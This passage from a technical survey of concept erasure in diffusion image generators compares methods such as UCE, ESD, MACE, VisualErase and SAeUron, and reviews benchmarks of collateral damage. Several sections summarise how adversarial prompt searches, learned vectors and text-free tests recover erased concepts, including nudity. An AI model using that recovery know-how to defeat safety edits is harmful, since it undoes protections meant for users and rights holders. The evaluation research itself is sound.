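A small cue can still describe a concept in terms of other concepts. An English springer is a medium-sized spaniel with long ears and brown and white patches. If an edit removed the breed but left spaniels, long ears and patches, as it was supposed to, a well-chosen vector might combine these into an image that a classifier would label as a springer. Someone worried about what the model can output would count this as a failure of erasure, but it wouldn't show that the edit had left the original knowledge of the breed in place.

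*PROBE* (2026), a study of text-to-video generators, notes that a learned vector may capture things that usually appear with a concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a vector fitted to pictures of golf balls might mainly produce grass. The study therefore adds a check that ties the recovered video to the structure of the original concept over space and time. This makes the test more likely to find the right concept, but it also strengthens the cue by adding information about the original.

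In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the added signal comes from the original model. It could make the concept appear even when the prompt didn't ask for it, so it clearly carries information about the concept. Random disturbances of the same kind didn't produce cats, and signals for the wrong concept succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, so the erased model doesn't draw cats whenever something disturbs it. Neither control can show how much of the cat came from the signal, because the cat signal, unlike the controls, contains information about cats. The researchers acknowledge this, listing the synthesis of the concept "from supplied information" among the possible explanations.

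The published version of the study by Lu and colleagues adds a test in which a separate classifier guides the picture as it forms. This test recovered traces of concepts from models that had withstood other tests. But the classifier has learned to recognise the concept, so here too some of the content may come from outside the generator.

What would settle the matter is a model trained in the same way but without the concept. If a cue works no better on the erased model than on that one, the edit has left nothing that this cue can reach. Let $R$ be the share of pictures that show the concept when each model receives the same cue. A simple measure of what the erased model retains is

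$$\frac{R_{\text{erased}} - R_{\text{never}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{never}}}$$

It is 0 if the erased model responds like one that never learned the concept and 1 if it responds like the original.

The gradient-ascent model is a very rough substitute for a model that never learned the concept. When the original model runs the first ten steps of an image and the UCE model finishes it, the measure is (62.1 − 3.2) / (78.0 − 3.2), or about 0.79. When the UCE model fills in a missing square of a picture, the measure is (69.1 − 61.7) / (77.7 − 61.7), or about 0.46. The missing square gave the higher raw score (69.1 against 62.1), but the partly formed image is better evidence that UCE left the objects in the model.

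The substitute may give values that are too low, if gradient ascent left some of the concept behind, or too high, if a healthy model that had never learned the concept would do better than this damaged one. Still, the cue would have to contribute a lot to explain the whole gap between 3.2 and 62.1 per cent, so UCE probably left most of these objects in the model.

### What a failed test rules out

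When a recovery test fails, the concept may be gone, or the test may have used the wrong cue. Van Gogh's style, for example, hardly returned with the sparse signals that SAE-Audit builds from a few dozen features. Shi and colleagues then tried a dense signal, which uses the average difference in the original model's activity across a whole layer. This brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. Averaged over all the style tests, the dense signal succeeded 37 per cent of the time and the sparse one 24 per cent. For objects, the dense signal succeeded 20 per cent of the time and the sparse one 68 per cent.

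The low scores for styles in the earlier table therefore don't show that erasure works better on styles than on objects. A style may be spread over more features than an object is, so a signal built from a few of them would miss it. The low scores for copyrighted characters could have a similar explanation, although the dense signal did even worse on those.

RECE shows the same thing with text. A search for prompts that bring back the erased object succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time with RECE and 26.8 per cent with UCE, which made RECE look like a clear improvement. With a learned vector, the rates rose to 58.2 per cent for RECE and 71.2 per cent for UCE. In one case, Lu and colleagues recovered a church by adding noise after both kinds of text search had failed.

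Tests that recover an erased concept therefore need different controls from tests that fail to. When a test succeeds, its result should be compared with that of a model that never learned the concept, and the score should depend on the concept, not its surroundings. When a test fails, the same test should succeed on the original model and on an edited model known to retain the concept. Otherwise, the test may have failed because the cue was too weak. The erased model should also draw other things normally from the same kind of cue, which would distinguish the loss of one concept from general damage.

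## What does removal by name miss, and what does it damage?

Removal by name often misses subtypes, indirect descriptions and things that captions never mention. It also weakens other concepts, especially those that share words or visual features with the target. Both errors appear with ordinary prompts. We would expect them from the worked edit of the cross-attention matrices, because the edit's effect on a text depends on vector overlap, not meaning.

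### Subtypes and synonyms

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested what happens when the erased word is a broad category. Their benchmark, Side Effect Evaluation, covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, such as vehicles and furniture. Each object has 64 prompts that name it with or without a size, colour and material, from "car" to "small red wooden car". They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, including UCE, MACE, ESD and AdvUnlearn, and made four pictures per prompt.

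Erasing "vehicle" had almost no effect on prompts for particular vehicles. CLIP, used as a classifier, found a vehicle in 92 to 95 per cent of the resulting pictures, depending on the method, compared with 96 per cent before erasure. In eight of the 11 categories, the equivalent figure stayed above 78 per cent with every method. Kitchenware and indoor items were the main exceptions, at roughly 60 per cent.

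The methods did better when the erased word named the object itself. The object still appeared in 23 to 34 per cent of pictures across all its prompts, down from 93 per cent, and more often when the prompt was more detailed. For example, erasing "bird" stopped the models from drawing birds for the plain prompt but not for "red bird". Erasing the variants as well doesn't necessarily solve this. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "couch" at once, the models still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, although models edited with RECE and MACE still drew something like a couch.

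Synonyms cause similar trouble. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) presents EraseBench, which has over 100 concepts grouped by how they relate to each other. A test might erase "cat", prompt the model with the synonyms "kitten" and "tabby", and check that it can still draw tigers and cheetahs. Other tests cover artists with similar styles, members of the same category (goldfish and guppies) and things that usually come in pairs (the sun and the moon). The table shows the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the concept in the prompt. The first two columns of figures should be low and the others high.

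| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar-looking objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

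After every removal method, synonyms were better than the name at producing the target concept. Receler, which trains small add-on modules against prompts that still evoke the concept, came closest to stopping both.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Receler also did the most harm to similar artists, whose styles CLIP recognised in 23 per cent of pictures instead of 69. UCE barely affected these artists but left most of the synonyms working. This looks like a trade-off between missing synonyms and damaging similar concepts, though not a fixed one. ESD and Receler did equal harm to similar-looking objects, yet synonyms still worked half the time after ESD and only a fifth of the time after Receler.

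In Amara and colleagues' examples, a model edited to remove koalas could no longer draw a tree kangaroo properly, and erasing Degas changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt. When a related concept still appeared, it often had misplaced body parts or looked blurred. Eleven people compared pairs of pictures of concepts that were meant to stay, one from the original model and one from an edited model. They mostly preferred the original model's pictures for quality and lack of distortion. On how well the pictures matched the prompt, UCE came closer to a tie with the original.

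The obvious way to protect the neighbours is to put them on the preserve list. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the list one by one, the pictures of those animals improved, but cats gradually came back. We would expect this from the overlap between text vectors, because an edit that must leave "tiger" alone has less room to change "cat" if their vectors have much in common. The evidence that cats came back is a set of example pictures, so it is unclear how often this happens.

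Removing a concept can also damage concepts that are unrelated in meaning but that CLIP places close to it. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) took the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to each erased concept and made ten pictures of each. For Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the words included "banana" and "lemon". The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a recognisable banana in eight pictures out of ten. After Pikachu was removed, the number fell to six with UCE, four with MACE, two with ESD and one with Receler. MACE also got the banana's colour wrong in an example picture, so it seems to have removed some of the yellow along with Pikachu.

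Ten pictures per word is a small sample, but the average across all concepts shows the same problem. The original model drew the neighbouring words correctly 59 per cent of the time. This fell to 54 per cent with UCE, 32 with Receler, 31 with MACE and 26 with ESD.

### Colours, counting and position

When an object is erased from a model, its attributes may appear on something else in the picture. Saha and colleagues erased one object and then prompted the model for it alongside another, such as a wooden bench and a bird. With the bench erased, the model drew a wooden bird. The second object took on the first one's attribute in 35 per cent of pictures before erasure and in 52 to 61 per cent afterwards.

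Part of that rise may come from the missing bench rather than from damage to the model. Without a bench, "wooden" has only the bird left to describe, so any successful erasure might have this effect. Giving the original model the same prompt without the word "bench" would be a useful control. The automatic checkers also seem to pass too many pictures. They found the first object with the right attribute in about 92 per cent of the original model's pictures, whereas Grimal and colleagues' object detector found the first of two objects, whatever its attributes, in only 80 per cent of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

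Damage to prompts unrelated to the target is harder to explain away. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested the edited models on harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog", using two standard benchmarks for colour, texture, counting, position and combinations of objects. They also rewrote 200 prompts that had produced nudity to remove only the nudity, changing "a naked man" to "a man".

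The table gives results for some of the methods. The figures are automatic scores out of 1, except for the share of nudity removed and FID.

| Method | Nudity removed | Colour | Counting | Two objects | Rewritten prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0.357 | 0.449 | 0.351 | 0.273 | 17.87 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.351 | 0.455 | 0.343 | 0.233 | 18.34 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.351 | 0.430 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 18.24 |
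| ESD | 93.0% | 0.260 | 0.405 | 0.240 | 0.248 | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.263 | 0.358 | 0.242 | 0.173 | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.171 | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.097 | 18.48 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 73.11 |

AdvUnlearn scored about half as well as the original model on colour and counting, but its FID hardly changed. FID doesn't measure whether pictures match their prompts, so a model can draw convincing pictures of the wrong things and still get a good score. EraseDiff removed all the nudity, but it also removed almost everything else.

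The 17 methods lowered the colour score by an average of 29 per cent, but a few models that had nearly collapsed account for much of this. The median drop was 15 per cent. Scores for placing objects to the left or right of each other fell by a larger percentage, but the original model could hardly do this, scoring only 0.033 for position on one benchmark.

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removing nudity and keeping these abilities. ACE is a clear exception. It removed nearly all the nudity and kept almost all of the original scores for colour, counting and two objects, but it lost 15 per cent on the rewritten prompts, which are the harmless prompts closest to the target. A cautious version of another method, ResAlign, lost only 6 per cent on average on one of the general benchmarks but 41 per cent on the rewritten prompts, so general tests can miss damage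 close to the target.

It is less clear why removing nudity should affect counting. Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the effect to the cross-attention layers that all concepts share. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

### Training on the concept in context

Describing a concept more fully, rather than by a single name, might reduce both what removal misses and what it damages. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that a keyword represents a concept poorly because the generator learned the concept from many different captions. They added random noise to the text vectors for "a photo of Church". At a noise ratio of 0.3, an image classifier still listed a church among its five best guesses for 91 per cent of the pictures. At 0.5, it did so for 54 per cent. A church can therefore be produced from a region of text vectors, and an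 edit aimed at one point may leave much of that region unchanged.

Training on more prompts is only part of their solution. Suppose that an editor wants to erase the actor Henry Cavill and replace him with "a man". If "Henry Cavill waving" also has to produce what "a man" produces, the training removes the waving along with the actor. Pham and colleagues therefore put the same context on both sides, so that "Henry Cavill waving" should produce what "a man waving" used to produce:

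$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, t, \tau(c + c_e)) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, t, \tau(c + c_a)) \rVert^2$$

Here $c_e$ is the name to erase, $c_a$ is its replacement, $c$ is the context and $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ is the original network. The plus sign joins the words into one prompt. Both prompts have the same context, so they differ mainly in the person.

The best evidence for the matched contexts comes from a test that erased five objects at once. It compared ordinary training on the name with two ways of adding varied prompts.

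| Training | Erasure succeeded | Other objects survived |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, name only | 89.1% | 47.0% |
| ESD, varied prompts | 98.7% | 35.0% |
| ESD, varied prompts with matched contexts | 95.4% | 73.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 45.9% |
| AdvUnlearn with matched contexts | 98.8% | 73.2% |

Varied prompts alone made the erasure more thorough but damaged other objects more. Matching the contexts preserved far more of those objects, though it made the erasure slightly less thorough.

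The gains also appeared with people. After ESD removed ten celebrities, a vision-language model rated the resemblance to them at 11.8 out of 100. Matched contexts reduced this to 5.5 and raised the score for people the model was meant to keep from 31.7 to 46.2. With AP, another fine-tuning method, matched contexts reduced resemblance to the video-game character Mario from 8.1 to 3.8 on prompts that evoked him without naming him. In 50 comparisons across five kinds of target, Pham and colleagues count 37 improvements, 6 ties and 7 losses.

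The case is weaker for UCE, which has no noise predictions to match. Pham and colleagues instead mix a little of the context into the vectors for the target's name and add the context to the preserve list. Their preferred mixture is 99.9 per cent the original vector, so it can hardly cover many more ways of describing the target. Presumably much of the effect comes from the additions to the preserve list. This version erased the celebrities slightly better than ordinary UCE, but the rating for people meant to be kept fell from 31.4 to 24.4, even though a CLIP-based score for the same people improved. It also left Mario more recognisable.

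### Concepts that captions leave out

Varied wording can't help if no wording reliably evokes the concept. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models*, studied watermarks, which appeared in 11 per cent of Stable Diffusion's pictures for a set of prompts that didn't ask for them. Adding the word "watermark" to a prompt didn't make one more likely. Across 1,000 samples, the correlation between the word and the thing was −0.08. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.21, but a correlation of that size in 1,000 samples would have a p-value of about 0.01. Either way, the link is very weak and runs in the wrong direction.)

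Liu and colleagues suspect that the generator learned from watermarked pictures whose captions didn't mention the watermarks. Such training wouldn't teach the network to draw a watermark in response to the word "watermark". ESD and negative prompts both rely on how a name changes the noise prediction, and here that change wouldn't point towards watermarks.

The results fit this explanation. Watermarks appeared in 11.1 per cent of the original model's pictures, compared with 11.3 per cent after ESD, 10.8 per cent with Forget-Me-Not, 11.1 per cent with a negative prompt and 9.9 per cent with Safe Latent Diffusion. In an example picture, the cross-attention for the word "watermark" was also not concentrated on the watermark.

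To check the suspected cause, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures containing QR codes, watermarks or text that the captions didn't mention. Only a quarter of the pictures in the QR-code set contained a code, but the fine-tuned model put one in 75 per cent of its output. ESD cut this to 18 per cent, so removal by name doesn't always fail in such cases. But the pictures became much worse, with FID rising from 65.8 to 91.0. Liu and colleagues think this is because ESD trains the model away from its own pictures, most of which contained a QR code whether or not the name caused it.

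A concept can also be absent from the prompt but present in the captions. With the user prompts from *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Liu and colleagues found that ESD cut the share of inappropriate pictures from 39 to 19 per cent. The generator had evidently learned which images go with words such as "nudity", so removal by name could reduce this content even when users hadn't asked for it.

### Benchmarks that go beyond the name

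A method can pass a test that uses only the target's name by blocking just that name. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) therefore introduces a benchmark of 206 concepts that also uses synonyms and descriptions. For example, one description of a dog mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail. The table shows the paper's results for the same 79 everyday objects that Saha and colleagues used, converted to the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the object. The last two columns cover objects that were meant to stay.

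| Method | Name | Synonym | Short description | Long description | Random other objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 | 93.4 | 86.0 |

MACE is far better than UCE at blocking an object when the prompt names it, but UCE is slightly better when the prompt is a long description. Testing on random objects also misses much of the collateral damage, since MACE seems to barely affect them but clearly affects objects similar to the removed one. The edits did reduce what long descriptions could produce. These prompts generated the object half as often after ESD as before, and only about a third as often after UCE.

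The descriptions are a weaker test for celebrities, because the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right person from a short description only 4 per cent of the time. Descriptions of art styles have the same problem to a lesser extent.

Wei and colleagues also checked for social bias by comparing pictures of "a person" with pictures from prompts that specified a gender or ethnicity. By their CLIP-based measure, "a person" looked more like a man after ESD than before. They write that ESD increased ethnic bias too, but in their table of CLIP results those scores fall or stay the same.

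Benchmarks can give very different results for the same method. For UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Saha and colleagues report that about 67 per cent of other concepts survived, while *EMMA* reports 93 per cent for random objects and 86 per cent for similar ones. Saha and colleagues used longer prompts that include sizes, colours and materials, which may explain some of the gap. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) present a software library that tests twelve methods on the same nine measures. They report that inconsistent testing had hidden significant trade-offs between erasure and picture quality.

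Moon and colleagues compared seven methods on 33 concepts, using about 10,000 varied prompts per concept written by a language model. UCE cut the share of pictures showing celebrities from 63 to 0.1 per cent, but unsafe content fell only from 65 to 60 per cent. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' test, UCE had removed 93.5 per cent of nudity. The results for unsafe content and nudity don't contradict each other, because the tests cover different content and use different detectors, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of UCE.

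MACE cut unsafe content from 65 to 34 per cent with English prompts, but had no benefit when the prompts were translated into five other European languages. With the translated prompts, the original model produced unsafe content 32 per cent of the time and the MACE model 35 per cent.

No method was best on all nine measures. Receler was best at removing the target but worst at drawing the rest of the prompt. UCE had the best average rank, although it came sixth out of seven at removing the target. The average can be misleading because only three of the nine measures test removal, while the others test image quality, preservation of neighbouring concepts or efficiency. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 would rank second if it were included as an eighth method.

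## Can a concept be erased without relying on its name?

Training on pictures of a concept can erase it without using any text, at least in small tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most of the gain, though, came from correcting the generator's prediction for an empty prompt, which most removal methods leave unchanged. Other methods based on pictures or internal features still use the concept's name at some point, as do most methods for newer generators.

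### Adding pictures to the name

*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents Co-Erasing, an extension of ESD. The original generator first makes pictures of the target from a prompt such as "a photo of a church". In each training update, the network receives one of these pictures along with the concept's name. Temporary cross-attention layers process the picture, and the network adds their output to that of the ordinary text layers. The training target is the same as ESD's, except that the concept prediction uses both the name and the picture. The finished generator doesn't need the temporary layers.

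A picture of a church may also contain trees, which the training could damage. Co-Erasing therefore filters each picture with an attention step in which the picture supplies the queries and the concept's name supplies both the keys and the values:

$$c_{\text{image}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{picture}}K_{\text{name}}^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\text{name}}$$

As written, the formula for the filtered version of Co-Erasing uses the text vectors of the name as its values, so the cue is still a blend of those vectors, and the picture sets only their proportions.

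The table shows what happened when the researchers erased nudity with different cues.

| Cue during training | Nudity with unaltered test prompts | Nudity after a search for difficult prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only (ESD) | 20.4% | 76.1% | 17.3 |
| Name and unfiltered pictures | 4.3% | 32.6% | 23.0 |
| Filtered pictures only | 4.2% | 27.1% | 24.6 |
| Name and filtered pictures | 0.9% | 17.0% | 18.8 |

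Pictures made the erasure much more thorough, and the filter undid most of the harm to image quality. Adding more words for nudity worked less well, since the benefit soon levelled off while image quality declined. The generator's own pictures also worked better than real photographs, which left nudity in 33.9 per cent of cases after the search. The researchers suggest that the generator's pictures more closely match what it has learned.

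They also argue that pictures describe a concept better than words do. The nude images that models still produced after erasure had higher CLIP similarity to other nude images than to the word "nudity". This is weak evidence, because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions, so two images usually score as more alike than an image and a text.

Training on pictures can also damage things that only look like the target. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, tested this with objects that look like guns or appear in similar contexts, and with other sea and freshwater animals after erasing tench, a kind of fish. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the requested object was still recognisable.

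| Method | Camera, after erasing guns | Phone, after erasing guns | Goldfish, after erasing tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| ESD | 68.3 | 79.6 | 75.9 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 93.9 | 59.6 |
| Co-Erasing | 39.7 | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| TICoE | 92.1 | 95.9 | 96.3 |

TICoE, the team's own method, uses a language model to write varied descriptions of the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower", and blends their text vectors in random proportions at each update. It also adds noise to a generated picture of the target and processes the result at three sizes, so that training can draw on both details and surroundings. It then applies ESD's loss.

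Most of the percentages in the table are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 65 pictures, but the gap between 40 and 92 per cent for cameras is far too large to be chance. It is less clear which part of TICoE protects the cameras, because the comparison of its parts covered removal and general image quality, but not similar-looking objects. In that comparison, a search for difficult prompts brought back guns in 2 per cent of cases with the full method, 38 per cent without the blended descriptions and 16 per cent without the processing at several sizes.

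Co-Erasing and TICoE both inherit a limitation from ESD. Their losses train the network's predictions when it is given a cue for the concept, but do not constrain its predictions when the prompt is empty.

### Pairs of pictures with and without the concept

In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the target concept with pairs of pictures, one showing the concept and the other edited to remove it. For Van Gogh, they used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make ten realistic versions of each of 100 pictures, keeping the outlines and depth close to the original. For Taylor Swift, they replaced the face in 50 pictures with an invented one and left every pixel outside the face area unchanged. For nudity, they added clothes to 109 pictures.

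Training gives the network a noisy source picture and teaches it to respond as if the counterpart lay under the noise. Let $x_{\text{src}}$ be the source, $x_{\text{ref}}$ the counterpart, and $a$ and $b$ the weights of the image and the noise:

$$x_t = a\,x_{\text{src}} + b\,\epsilon$$

A noise prediction $e$ implies that the clean image is $(x_t - b\,e)/a$. Setting this equal to the counterpart and solving for $e$ gives the training target:

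$$e_{\text{target}} = \frac{x_t - a\,x_{\text{ref}}}{b} = \epsilon + \frac{a}{b}\,(x_{\text{src}} - x_{\text{ref}})$$

The target is the true noise plus a term for the difference between the two pictures, so the network learns to remove the concept as if it were noise. Suppose one number in the grid is 0.8 in the source and 0.2 in the counterpart, the noise is 0.5, and the picture and the noise are both weighted by 0.71. The noisy value is 0.923 and the target is 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.1. Removing that much noise leaves 0.923 − 0.71 × 1.1 = 0.142, which is the counterpart's 0.2 multiplied by its weight. Where the two pictures are identical, the target is the true noise.

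The extra term grows as the noise gets lighter. The same difference adds about 0.18 to the target when the weights are 0.28 for the image and 0.96 for the noise, and about 1.8 when they are 0.95 and 0.32. The squared error is therefore much larger when the concept remains in a nearly finished picture than when it remains under heavy noise.

Each update applies this target twice, once with the source picture's prompt $c$ and once with the empty prompt:

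$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-e_{\text{target}}\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)-e_{\text{target}}\rVert^2$$

If the training succeeds, the two predictions agree and classifier-free guidance has no difference to amplify. In the example, both are 1.1, so a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 1.1 + 7.5 × (1.1 − 1.1) = 1.1. The correction should therefore stay the same at any guidance scale, whereas guidance enlarges ESD's correction.

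Another loss term protects other content. It adds noise to the counterparts and keeps the network's predictions for them close to the original model's, choosing at random between the prompt and the empty prompt. For Van Gogh, training changed all the attention layers and took 14 minutes on one H100 graphics card, compared with 30 minutes for STEREO. (Neither figure includes preparing the pictures.)

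A person or a detector still has to decide which pictures show the concept, but the half of the training that uses the empty prompt contains no words.

### How well VisualErase works

Xiang and colleagues tested Van Gogh's style on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a style classifier to judge the results. They ran six recovery tests that search for other prompts or text vectors, and one that uses no text. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the style appeared. For the six text-based tests, it shows only the highest score.

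| Method | Ordinary prompts | Highest text-based score | Text-free test | FID | Match to the prompt (CLIP score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 96 | 76 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 60 | 14.5 | 25.9 |
| MACE | 4 | 56 | 72 | 12.4 | 23.5 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 72 | 13.8 | 26.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 44 | 68 | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 26.5 |

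AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which both search for texts that still evoke the target, scored 0 per cent with ordinary prompts. In the text-free test, the style returned in 68 per cent of cases with AdvUnlearn and 46 per cent with STEREO, compared with 76 per cent for the unedited model. VisualErase scored 0 per cent on every test. The text-free test has only 50 cases, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

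A further experiment kept the same pairs of pictures and changed which predictions the training corrected.

| Prediction corrected | Style returned in the text-free test | FID |
|---|---|---|
| With the prompt | 66% | 16.0 |
| With the empty prompt | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, with protection for other content | 0% | 14.7 |

This is the best evidence that erasure can work without a name. Training on pictures without text nearly stopped the style from returning, but it badly damaged image quality until the researchers added the protection. Pictures alone are also not enough, since correcting only the prompted prediction left the style recoverable in 66 per cent of cases.

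The result also depended on which layers were trained. When only the key and value matrices in cross-attention were trained, the text-free test still brought the style back 46 per cent of the time. Training only self-attention reduced this to zero, although one of the text-based tests still brought the style back in three of 50 cases. This fits the earlier evidence that edits to cross-attention leave much of a concept in place.

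The same group developed VisualErase and the text-free test. The test measures what the generator draws without a prompt, which is the behaviour that VisualErase trains, so a good score partly shows that the training met its own goal. Such tests can also detect a concept that isn't there. *TINA+* (2026), which introduces this test, reports that a less constrained version could produce recognisable pictures resembling the target even from a network with random weights. The added constraints should reduce that problem. It is unclear whether anyone outside the group has tested VisualErase.

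The results for Taylor Swift are similar. The text-free test recovered her likeness in 94 per cent of cases after STEREO and 6 per cent after VisualErase. In the text-based tests, the recovery rate after VisualErase was at most 8 per cent, and Xiang and colleagues found no recognisable likeness in the eight pictures that the face detector had counted.

The nudity results depend heavily on the detector. In the text-free test, VisualErase scored 0 per cent by the researchers' main measure and 19.5 per cent by NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector. In one of the text-based tests, it scored 0 per cent by the main measure and 30.5 per cent by NudeNet, slightly worse than STEREO's 25.4 per cent. Xiang and colleagues show that NudeNet wrongly flags things such as armour, male torsos and blurred patches. But their own measure is deliberately cautious and missed four of the 19 nude pictures in the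 labelled set used to choose its thresholds, so the true rate may be above zero.

VisualErase also needed different settings for nudity. It changed a selected tenth of the weights outside cross-attention and trained for 5,000 updates instead of 1,000. For an object, the tench, the researchers show only example pictures because the classifier kept mistaking other fish and fishing scenes for tench. All of these tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4.

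Image quality on ordinary captions stayed close to the original, as measured by the FID and CLIP scores for Van Gogh. But these captions are a weak test of damage to related concepts, and Xiang and colleagues report no scores for similar artists. This gap is important because the network is trained to turn one painter's style into realism even without a prompt, which could easily weaken other painters' styles too.

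### Hiding a concept behind a learned prompt

Prompt reliance can also help with removal if the aim is to control access to a concept rather than destroy it. In *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts*, Bui, Doan and colleagues (2024) train a generator to draw a concept only when it receives an extra set of learned vectors. The developer keeps these vectors and releases the generator without them.

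Let $c$ be the concept's name, $c_n$ a neutral text such as "a photo", and $p$ the learned prompt. The training minimises

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(c)-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(c_n)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(c,p)-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(c)\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ is the original network. The left-hand term makes the name alone behave like the neutral text. The other makes the name and the learned prompt together behave as the name used to. Training alternates between finding a $p$ that restores the concept and adjusting the network's weights.

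The researchers hid five kinds of object at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4, repeating the test with four different sets. A classifier recognised the hidden objects in 0.8 per cent of pictures made with ordinary prompts and in 71.5 per cent of those made with the learned prompt, close to the original model's 78.0 per cent.

Bui and colleagues expected moving a concept into the learned prompt to also reduce damage to other objects, but the evidence is mixed. When the training included a list of objects to preserve, the generator drew them correctly in 75.3 per cent of pictures, compared with 62.1 per cent for UCE with the same information. Without the list, it drew them correctly in only 26.6 per cent, slightly above UCE's 23.4 per cent but well below ESD's 41.2 per cent, so the list accounts for most of the protection.

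The learned prompt is small compared with the network, so the network must still hold most of the information needed to draw the object. The method therefore avoids the concept by design rather than removing it. The concept stays hidden only if no other input works as well as the withheld prompt. This condition is hard to meet, given how often learned vectors recovered objects from models edited with UCE and ESD-x.

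### Suppressing features inside the network

Another approach is to find the internal activity that accompanies a concept and suppress it during generation. Cywiński and Deja (2025) do this in *SAeUron* with sparse autoencoders, which SAE-Audit later used to look for traces of erased concepts. They train one autoencoder for styles and one for objects, each on the output of a single cross-attention block across all generation steps.

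To choose which features to suppress, they generate pictures with and without the concept and compare each feature's share of the total activity:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\text{with}}}-\frac{\mu_i^{\text{without}}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activity of feature $i$. If a feature supplies 4 per cent of the activity in pictures of butterflies and 0.1 per cent in other pictures, its score is 0.039. During generation, SAeUron multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative number whenever they are more active than average, and passes the altered activity to the next block. Changing about two features per object was enough to remove the object.

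The features seem to track what the picture shows as well as what the prompt names. They could identify the object from activity in the empty-prompt run, which receives the partly formed image but not the word. Choosing the features still depends partly on the name, because Cywiński and Deja generate the comparison pictures from prompts that name each concept.

SAeUron was tested on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects with its own fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It removed the target style in 97 per cent of pictures and kept other styles in 99 per cent. UCE removed the target style slightly more often (98 per cent) but kept other styles in only 60 per cent of pictures. For objects, SAeUron removed the target in 84 per cent of pictures and kept other objects in 90 per cent. SalUn, which retrains the weights that matter most to the target, did better on both measures,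 with 87 and 96 per cent.

SAeUron lost little accuracy when tested with a search for prompts that would defeat it. That search used text, so it doesn't show how well SAeUron resists other cues. SAeUron also leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model can remove the filter. It slows generation by about 10 per cent and works less well on concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds that an autoencoder trained without labels may spread one concept over several features, which makes the concept harder to remove.

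Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, switch off parts of the network permanently. They work on FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer with 12 billion weights. Most training-based methods correct the prediction at individual steps, but this one compares only the finished pictures:

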